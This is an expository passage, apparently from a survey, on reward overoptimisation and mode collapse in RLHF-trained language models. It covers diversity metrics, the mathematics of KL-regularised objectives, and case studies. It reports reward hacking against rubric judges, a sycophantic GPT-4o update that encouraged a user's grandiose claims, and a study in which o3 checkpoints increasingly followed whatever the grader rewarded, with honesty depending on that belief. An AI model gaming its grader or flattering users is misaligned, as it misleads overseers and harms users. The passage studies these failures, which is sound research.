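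The problem persists when a list of written criteria replaces the learned reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to satisfy medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each answer met each criterion. Every 20 steps, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores fell more than 21 points from their peak.

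The stronger judge is also a language model, but a constant bias in its scores could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step reduced the decline. Late in the science training, the average score from the stronger judge was 57.4% with this change and 50.4% without it, though the peaks were similar. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change helps because a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns less reward when that criterion is sometimes left out.

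*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a starker case in legal reasoning. After GRPO training, a model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

Average scores could also hide overoptimisation on particular prompts. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) followed individual prompts between checkpoints of small policies, about the size of GPT-2. In 3 of 12 settings, reward rose while a judge's score fell on some prompts, but never on average. The evidence is weak because noise could produce much of this. In the most aggressive setting, the two scores rose together 26 times, fell together 27 times, and moved in opposite directions 37 times one way and 30 times the other, which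 is similar to what unrelated scores would give.

### Errors among the highest scores

The exponential in the target distribution makes some reward errors much more harmful than others. Suppose the reference model's answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target distribution gives 63% of its probability to the top tenth of scores and less than 1% to the bottom half. A reward model could order the bottom half at random with almost no effect on the policy.

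*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) calculates how a proxy's errors at different quality levels affect the results of training. When the proxy reversed the order of the best answers, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but deteriorated as it grew. When the proxy ordered only the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest, results quickly approached those of a perfect reward. The calculation assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out the effect of surface features such as length. A padded answer of middling quality could still be scored in the top tenth.

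They also tested whether distinguishing better among the best answers improves training. They had GPT-4.1 refine grading rubrics after comparing either two good answers or two excellent ones, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the refined rubrics. On medical questions, the trained model beat a stronger version of the same model 22.4% of the time with rubrics from a good pair and 26.5% with rubrics from an excellent pair. Using four varied pairs of excellent answers raised this to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores on a benchmark with criteria written by physicians rose in the same order.

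How extreme the errors can get also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference model. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because moving a little probability to an answer with an enormous error adds little to the divergence. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, which makes this extreme failure less likely but does not guarantee safety, as the declining curves in ordinary experiments show.

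### Goblins and flattery in deployed models

OpenAI traced one such error through several generations of its models in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. By GPT-5.4, these words were most common in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. Those responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

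OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is close to the comparison in the covariance theorem, which predicts that a feature will become more common under weak optimisation if outputs with it score higher on average than outputs without it. The reward favoured playful language, and some playful answers mentioned goblins, which nobody had set out to reward.

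Although the reward was used only with the Nerdy prompt, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The target distribution does not explain this, because it treats each prompt separately. The increase spread because a single network produces both kinds of answer, so training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

A habit can spread further when developers train later models partly on answers from earlier ones. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If each model's answers become the starting point for the next, the effect compounds. A habit that starts in 1% of answers and receives 0.1 points of extra reward would reach 2.7% after one round at $\beta = 0.1$ and 60% after five. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered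 the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI instructed its coding version to avoid goblins.

A more serious case came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. In an exchange that Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged it. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. People often do prefer supportive answers at the moment they judge them, so this sycophancy, unlike the goblins, was not an accidental association in one reward.

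### Learning what the grader wants

In these cases the policy's habits fit the errors of one particular reward, but training may also teach a policy to work out what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. The other set reverses these preferences. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, while their response to the other authorities changed much less. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To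 check the method, the researchers applied it to a model deliberately trained to exploit its rewards, and the measured preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. The main result comes from a single training run, with beliefs that the researchers planted. If it holds more widely, correcting a known bias in the reward would not be enough, because such a policy would look for whatever the new grader rewards.

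### Overoptimisation is not mode collapse

Overoptimisation concerns the quality of a policy's answers and mode collapse concerns their variety, and the target distribution can produce either one alone.

Mode collapse can happen without overoptimisation. Suppose the reward model is perfect and two coffee jokes have true rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. If the reference model tells each half the time and $\beta$ is 0.001, the target distribution makes the better joke $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, which practically disappears. The average true reward still rises from 0.995 to almost 1.00, and it cannot diverge from the proxy because the two are identical.

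In the reverse case, a model tells 100 equally likely jokes, each with a plain version and a version that first flatters the user. The flattering version is worse and makes up 1% of each joke's tellings, but it earns 0.5 points more reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, flattery spreads to 60% of answers and their true quality falls. But training multiplies the probability of the flattering version by the same factor for every joke, so all 100 jokes remain equally likely.

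Answers can also lose quality and variety together. In the medical and science training by Yang and colleagues, the policy trained on the full rubrics lost quality and, late in training, drifted towards uniform, template-like answers.

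## What counts as mode collapse and how it is measured

Whether template-like answers count as mode collapse depends on how many different answers would have been acceptable. To make this exact, sort the possible responses to a prompt into kinds, for example by grouping every telling of the same joke. If the policy gives a response of kind $k$ with probability $p_k$, the effective number of kinds is

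$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A policy that tells four jokes equally often has an effective number of 4 kinds of response, while one that tells two jokes, 90% and 10% of the time, has an effective number of 1.4. A policy shows *mode collapse* on a prompt when this number is small even though many kinds of response would be acceptable. Someone has to decide how to sort responses into kinds and which kinds are acceptable, and this is difficult for some requests.

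### Arithmetic, random numbers, jokes and morals

A policy that always answers 408 to "What is 17 × 24?" has not collapsed, because the question has one acceptable answer. But if the user wants a worked solution, there are several good methods, and a policy that always uses the same one has narrowed. Uniform answers are also fine when a model is uncertain about a fact. If it assigns a claim an 80% probability, it should answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" four times in five.

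A request for a random whole number from 0 to 100 is the clearest case because the right distribution is known. All 101 numbers should be equally likely, which gives an effective number of 101. If a model gives one number 70% of the time and the other 100 equally often, the effective number is about 7.

Many jokes are acceptable, but nobody knows how often a model should tell each one. Repetition doesn't affect a user who asks once and gets a good joke, but it does affect someone who asks for ten, or a public that keeps hearing the same one.

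Whether a policy counts as collapsed on a contested moral question, such as whether eating meat is wrong, depends on how its responses are sorted. A policy that always answers yes has collapsed onto one view. A policy that always sets out the case for each side gives one kind of response but shows readers several views, while one that always replies that the question is up to the individual shows them none.

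### From image generators to text-davinci-002

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier method of generating images. A generator network turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to the many peaks, or modes, in real data, because the generator produces samples from only a few of them. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, for example, a generator may make many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

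Goodfellow's suggested explanation also bears on RLHF. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by always producing the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. In a GAN, the discriminator then learns to reject that image, and the generator moves on to another. A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so nothing drives the policy away from an answer that scores highly.

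In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher called janus applied the term to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often with over 99% probability on each token. If janus changed a sentence partway through the reply, the model usually returned to almost the same ending. It also strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while the original GPT-3 chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Because people have favourite numbers too, janus also tried prompts in which the number came from a fair die, and the newer model was still biased.

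The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but janus later reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. Those outputs came mostly from earlier fine-tuned models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have learned similar behaviour from their outputs, but OpenAI had not said how it trained them.

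A follow-up from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone, and across several prompts neither the fine-tuned models nor the base model was consistently more varied. A commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were still far more alike than its predecessor's. A few number prompts can't show whether RLHF makes poems less varied. The episode does show that fine-tuning on selected outputs can reduce the variety of a model's outputs without any reinforcement learning.

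### Related kinds of sameness

The number tests measured token entropy, which is how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Token entropy can be high even when the answers are all alike. A policy that always tells the same joke, but chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of 20 points, has 20 bits of entropy and can produce over a million different texts. A policy that chooses evenly among 16 jokes at the first token, then recites the chosen one word for word, has only 4 bits of entropy even though its answers are more varied.

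Sameness across different prompts is distinct from sameness across repeated samples from one prompt. In an anecdote that janus relays from Paul Christiano, OpenAI overoptimised a model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt was. The events leading up to the wedding could vary, so the stories might have looked diverse when measured by token entropy. Conversely, a policy could give a different answer to every prompt but repeat that answer exactly each time it gets the same prompt.

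*Model collapse* is distinct from mode collapse and refers to the degradation of models trained on text or images that other models generated. Mode collapse can contribute to it. In *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025), the first image generator lost variety because its architecture did not suit the data, and the distortion grew as each new generator learned from the previous one's images.

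### Whether different models give the same answers

Variety can also disappear across companies, and if every assistant gives the same answer, switching assistants doesn't help. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Artificial Hivemind* using Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They chose 100 requests and sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models, reporting detailed results for 25 of the models. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding and near 0 for unrelated ones.

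When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average.

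Jiang and colleagues prominently reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* by having a language model label what each response compared time to. In 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The responses were therefore concentrated, but they had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two main ones. Jiang and colleagues have since reworded their description to "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional plot. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models, which made it a favourable example for showing concentration.

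Their more general objection is that two responses to the same request are similar even when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Such pairs have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme only in comparison with responses to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains after correcting for this baseline. But the low end of the range between models, 0.71, is no higher than the typical similarity of two different ideas.

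Neither team has a usable measure of how varied people's own answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and most would finish the phrase "as busy as a" the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also tested six leading reward models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, then compared the averages with the models' scores. The scores matched people's ratings less well when responses were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed. The researchers worry that if a reward model gives equally good answers different scores, training will favour one of them.

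Part of the drop is unavoidable because the average ratings of about equally good responses differ largely by chance, so even an excellent reward model would match them less closely. A weaker correlation also doesn't show how large the unjustified gaps are. RewardBench 2's test with several right answers measures their size more directly.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct n-grams (runs of $n$ successive words) in a set of responses by the total number of n-grams. Karouzos and colleagues used a corrected version that divides by the number expected from random draws instead. Both versions measure only wording, so "Time is a river" and "hours flow past like a stream" count as varied because they share almost no n-grams, even though the idea is the same.

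Embedding distance, one minus the cosine similarity, is meant to capture differences in meaning. The two measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, Olmo 3's finished reasoning model used a wider range of phrases than its base model but told more similar stories. Karouzos and colleagues found that the n-gram measure rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished model, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

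Entailment measures use a classifier to judge whether one response implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They suit contested questions because opposing answers, such as "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong", may have similar embeddings. On PRISM's contested questions, the embedding distance between the reasoning model's answers after its first training stage was 78% lower than the base model's, but the answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several views or inconsistency. Entailment measures are of little use for jokes, which rarely imply or contradict each other.

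The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, estimates the effective number of different responses without sorting them into kinds first. For $n$ responses, let $K$ be the table of similarities between every two of them, with 1 for each response compared with itself. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

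This is the formula for the effective number of kinds, with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one. When responses are identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the responses.

If 16 responses are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If they form two groups of eight identical responses, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2. If 15 responses are identical and one differs, the nonzero eigenvalues are 15/16 and 1/16, and the score is $e^{0.234} \approx 1.26$.

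| 16 responses | Average distance between pairs | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| 15 identical, 1 different | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Two groups of 8 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Four groups of 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| All different | 1 | 16 |

The average distance differs little between four kinds of response and sixteen, whereas the Vendi score rises in proportion to the number of kinds. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the finished Olmo 3 models had a Vendi score of about 1.3, close to the score for the 15-to-1 split.

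A single score can't show whether a policy has one dominant answer with a few rare exceptions or a few slightly different answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proposes a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. For the 15-to-1 split, the score most sensitive to duplicates is 1.07, and the order 0.1 score, which gives rare items much more weight, is 1.86.

### What the scores leave out

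The Vendi score is only as accurate as the similarities used to compute it. If 16 responses express 16 different ideas but every pair has a similarity of 0.7, as is typical of the metaphors above, the score is 3.9 instead of 16. Karouzos and colleagues report that the score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models. Their embedding model also gives high similarities, averaging 0.68 for the base model's responses, so these figures show a real decline but shouldn't be read as a count of ideas.

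Embedding measures can also rise when the number of ideas does not. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The effective rank of the pooled responses, a close relative of the Vendi score, went from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, went from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change. (The labels have their own weakness, because the share of responses that fitted no idea roughly doubled.)

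These measures don't account for the quality of the responses. Random words would score as highly varied, and Friedman and Dieng recommend using their score alongside a measure of quality. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, build quality into the measure by counting only acceptable outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as acceptable if it ran without errors on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched, so the comparison didn't require embeddings.

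Versions of this measure can give very different scores for the same samples. One version divides the number of distinct working programs by the number of samples. Another compares pairs of samples and counts a working program and a broken one as different. If a model wrote the same working program eight times and broken code eight times, the first version would give 1/16. The pairwise version would give 0.53, the same score as if the model had written two different working programs eight times each.

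### Why sampling temperature matters

Every measure also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more or less random without changing the model. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, these become 91% and 9% at temperature 0.6.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Using the same temperature for every model is fair in one sense, but a temperature this low can reduce the base model's variety more than that of a finished model that already gives one token nearly all the probability at each step. Jiang and colleagues mostly sampled at 1.0, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

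Raising the temperature does not undo mode collapse. When janus tried a temperature of 1.4 on the question about bugs, little changed, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose one token has a probability of 98.9%, a sensible alternative has 0.1%, and a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.9, the first token falls to 30% and the nonsensical tokens together rise to 70%, but the sensible alternative still has less than 1%. Higher temperatures help only if the good alternatives are much more likely than the bad ones to begin with.

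### A narrow default and the loss of other views

All these measurements use prompts that leave the choice to the model. A policy that recommends meat dishes by default might still readily suggest a vegan dish to a vegan user. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes *default collapse*, in which a model rarely expresses other views unless asked, from *steerability loss*, in which it becomes less able to express them even when a user explicitly asks.

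They tested for both using CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end of one value at a time, using SFT for all three models, DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama-3.1. They held out all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. The experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but it doesn't measure how far this has happened in any product, because real assistants learn from many mixed signals.

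Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more gradually. The models at first followed instructions to take either side, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty also worsened the loss of steerability. Both effects appeared on topics absent from training and in free-form answers, although steerability took longer to decline in free-form answers.

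A model that fails to follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer but not give it. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues described one side to the model and asked which of the two answers expressed it. Performance on this recognition test often fell about as fast as steerability, and the model could identify the right answer in only a small share of the cases where steering failed.

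They then briefly trained the final Llama-3.1 models, whose steerability and recognition were both near zero, on recognition questions for both sides. Recognition and steerability each rose to over 90% on the test questions, while the models largely kept their one-sided default. This doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording and training on one may carry over to the other.

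The quick recovery suggests that the models had not forgotten the other view. A question counted as recognised only if the model matched both sides correctly, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model habitually chooses the trained answer whatever the question asks. In line with this, some partly trained models that no longer selected the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words. Recognition training seems to break the habit without widening the range of views the model expresses by default. To widen that range, Dierking and colleagues propose a separate method, stance-distribution matching, which sets a target for how often each view appears.

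## Why the training objective favours a few outputs

The standard RLHF objective sets a target for how often each answer should appear, although no developer chooses that target directly. It is the reference model's distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this target distribution is usually narrow. If they are right, a policy that keeps producing the same coffee joke may have been trained successfully on a flawed objective.

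### The argument

The first premise is a fact about the target distribution. Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels the constant $Z$, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The odds of two responses are therefore their odds in the reference model, multiplied by an exponential of the reward gap. The other premises concern practice:

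- **β is small.** Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common.
- **Learned rewards rarely tie.** A reward model outputs a decimal number, and two different texts almost never get exactly the same one.
- **Training moves the policy towards the target.** A gradient step that raises the objective also lowers the policy's KL divergence from the target distribution.

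If all of this holds, training gives nearly all the probability to the few responses with the highest scores. With a β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as an otherwise equal one.

That figure depends on the scale of the reward. Gaps fitted to people's choices make the effect easier to judge.

### The 60% example after optimisation

When 60% of annotators prefer joke A to joke B, the fitted reward gap is 0.41, or $\ln 1.5$. If the reference model produces both jokes equally often, the target odds of A over B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to 1.

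| β | Joke A | Joke B | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, a mild preference has become a near certainty.

Slocum and colleagues state the general rule as a proposition about two outcomes. If a share $p$ of the population prefers response $y$ to the alternative, the optimal policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to

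$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

The Bradley-Terry reward gap between two outputs is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the share of the population that prefers the first. In the odds formula, a β of 0.1 raises the population's preference odds to the tenth power, so an 80/20 split becomes about a million to one.

The same happens with more than two options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With equal reference probabilities and a β of 0.1, the target distribution assigns a probability of 99.996% to the higher minimum wage.

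The harm depends on why people disagreed. A model that almost always tells joke A does little harm if every annotator found the two jokes nearly equal, but if 40% of people would always choose B, those people rarely get the joke they prefer. Slocum and colleagues note that some sharpening is useful when disagreement comes from carelessness, since it works like a majority vote. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

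Slocum and colleagues also apply the proposition to word choice. They expect the optimal policy to use one of two synonyms nearly every time, even when annotators split almost evenly between them. This is true only at the lower end of their range of β. At β = 0.1, a 52/48 split becomes 69/31, so both words remain in use. At β = 0.01, it becomes 99.97/0.03.

Narrowing can also reduce a model's ability to solve problems. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A policy that nearly always uses constructions will keep failing on a problem that needs coordinates, even over many attempts.

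Developers can't just set β to 1, because the penalty would then preserve bad answers too. Suppose 90% of the reference model's jokes are clumsy ones that lose to joke A nine times out of ten, and A and B make up 5% each. At β = 1, more than half of the target distribution is still clumsy. Getting the clumsy jokes below 1% requires lowering β to about 0.3, which makes joke A nearly four times as common as B. In the formula, a bad joke differs from a good one that a minority prefers only in how far its reward falls below joke A's.

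Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which is true only in a particular sense, since the optimal policy would be narrower still without one. Their complaint is that the penalty does two jobs with one setting. The negative of the KL divergence splits into two terms:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy term $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. A developer who raises β to get more variety also pulls the policy closer to the reference model's output distribution.

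### Preference collapse

Those habits can remove a preference from the policy's outputs even when β is 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for cases where the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. To show why proportions matter, the paper gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90/10 or 20/80, so a model that outputs only the more popular choice is little help.

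Xiao and colleagues assume a perfect reward model, so their result does not depend on errors in the reward. At β = 1, the trained policy's odds are the reference odds times the preference odds, so they match the preference odds only if the reference model makes both responses equally likely. If the reference model produces response A 1% of the time and B 99%, and 60% of people prefer A, the target distribution produces the majority's choice only 1.5% of the time.

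In that case a smaller β raises A's share, to 37% at β = 0.1 and to half at about 0.09. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, in general, two responses are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In a toy problem with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, they predicted that the policy's most likely response would switch at a β of about 0.13, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. But the balancing value is different for every pair of responses, so no single β can balance them all.

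Xiao and colleagues found evidence that real reference models are this lopsided. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between the two responses. Each response's share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even.

This comparison overstates the problem because it concerns individual texts rather than kinds of answer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain the lopsided shares, since every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one. Suppose the reference model produces joke A and joke B equally often, but words A in a thousand equally likely ways and B in one. Each wording of A is then a thousandth as likely as the wording of B. A lopsided ratio between two texts therefore doesn't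 show that the model rarely expresses the opinion or idea in the less likely one.

Xiao and colleagues also cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models often assigned over 99% of their probability to the dominant opinion on a survey question. This result concerns opinions rather than texts. It is consistent with the formula, but it can't be used to distinguish the effect of a lopsided reference model from that of a small β.

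### Why forward KL does not solve the problem

Another common explanation attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. In the standard account, given by Lambert, minimising the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, heavily penalises a model $\pi$ for missing anything common in the target distribution $p$, so the model tends to cover every mode. Minimising the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, penalises the model for producing what is rare in $p$, so it can settle on one mode and ignore the rest. RLHF uses the reverse form, so switching to the forward form looks like an easy remedy.

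GX-Chen and colleagues object that this intuition comes from fitting a distribution too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve for data with two peaks. A flexible model can fit both peaks under either divergence. The penalty in RLHF also measures distance from the reference model, which is not the distribution that training aims for. Changing the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ changes that aim to

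$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. (This assumes that the reference model can produce a highest-scoring response.) GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that following the gradient of this new objective is not, in general, the same as minimising a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. The promise of covering every mode therefore doesn't carry over.

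The new target can also be narrow. Because $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward, the responses that score at least $g$ below the best one have a total probability of less than $\beta/g$. For the 60% example, the two penalties compare as follows.

| β | Joke B with reverse KL | Joke B with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in $4 \times 10^{17}$ | 1.2% |

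At β = 0.01, forward KL still gives joke B about once in 80 requests, while reverse KL practically never does. This difference is larger than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest when they write that coverage depends primarily on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities. But forward KL is just as slow to remove bad answers. At β = 0.1, the clumsy jokes that made up 90% of the reference model's output could keep up to 4% of the probability.

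Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a wider family of divergences. These all compare the policy with the reference model, so the policy inherits the reference model's imbalances. Adding an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$ weakens the reward's effect by replacing $e^{r/\beta}$ with $e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$, but the bonuses typically used in reinforcement learning are too small to change much.

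In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) still attribute mode collapse to the reverse direction of the divergence between the policy and the target. Training implicitly minimises this divergence, and a policy that can't match the target exactly may concentrate on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglect others. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the target itself can be narrow, since an imperfect policy can be narrower still.

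Experiments also suggest that the choice of divergence has some effect. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that training with verifiable rewards often improves a model's first attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem within several attempts. Their method, which uses other divergences calculated on samples from the initial policy, improved both measures on maths and database queries. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small model on maths, and suggests this was because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Both results come from verifiable rewards, where correct answers tie, so they mostly concern how training spreads probability among answers with equal rewards.

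### Where the premises are weaker

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce, but that probability can be far too small to matter. At β = 0.01, joke B has a probability of about 1 in $4 \times 10^{17}$. If a billion people each asked for a joke a thousand times a day, one of them would hear joke B about once in 1,100 years. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) infers from the nonzero probabilities that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but that inference fails when the probabilities are this small.

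Responses with exactly equal rewards are an exception. The exponential equals one, so their odds stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This holds for forward KL too. The objective therefore preserves any existing imbalance between them without adding to it. If a model solves a maths problem by algebra 95% of the time and by geometry 5%, and both solutions are correct and earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the 19-to-1 ratio.

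A learned reward model rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, but it may score two kinds of answer about equally. The odds of two jokes in the target distribution depend on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the tellings of each. If two jokes start out equally common and their tellings have the same distribution of scores, they stay equally common, even though the policy comes to favour the highest-scoring tellings of each.

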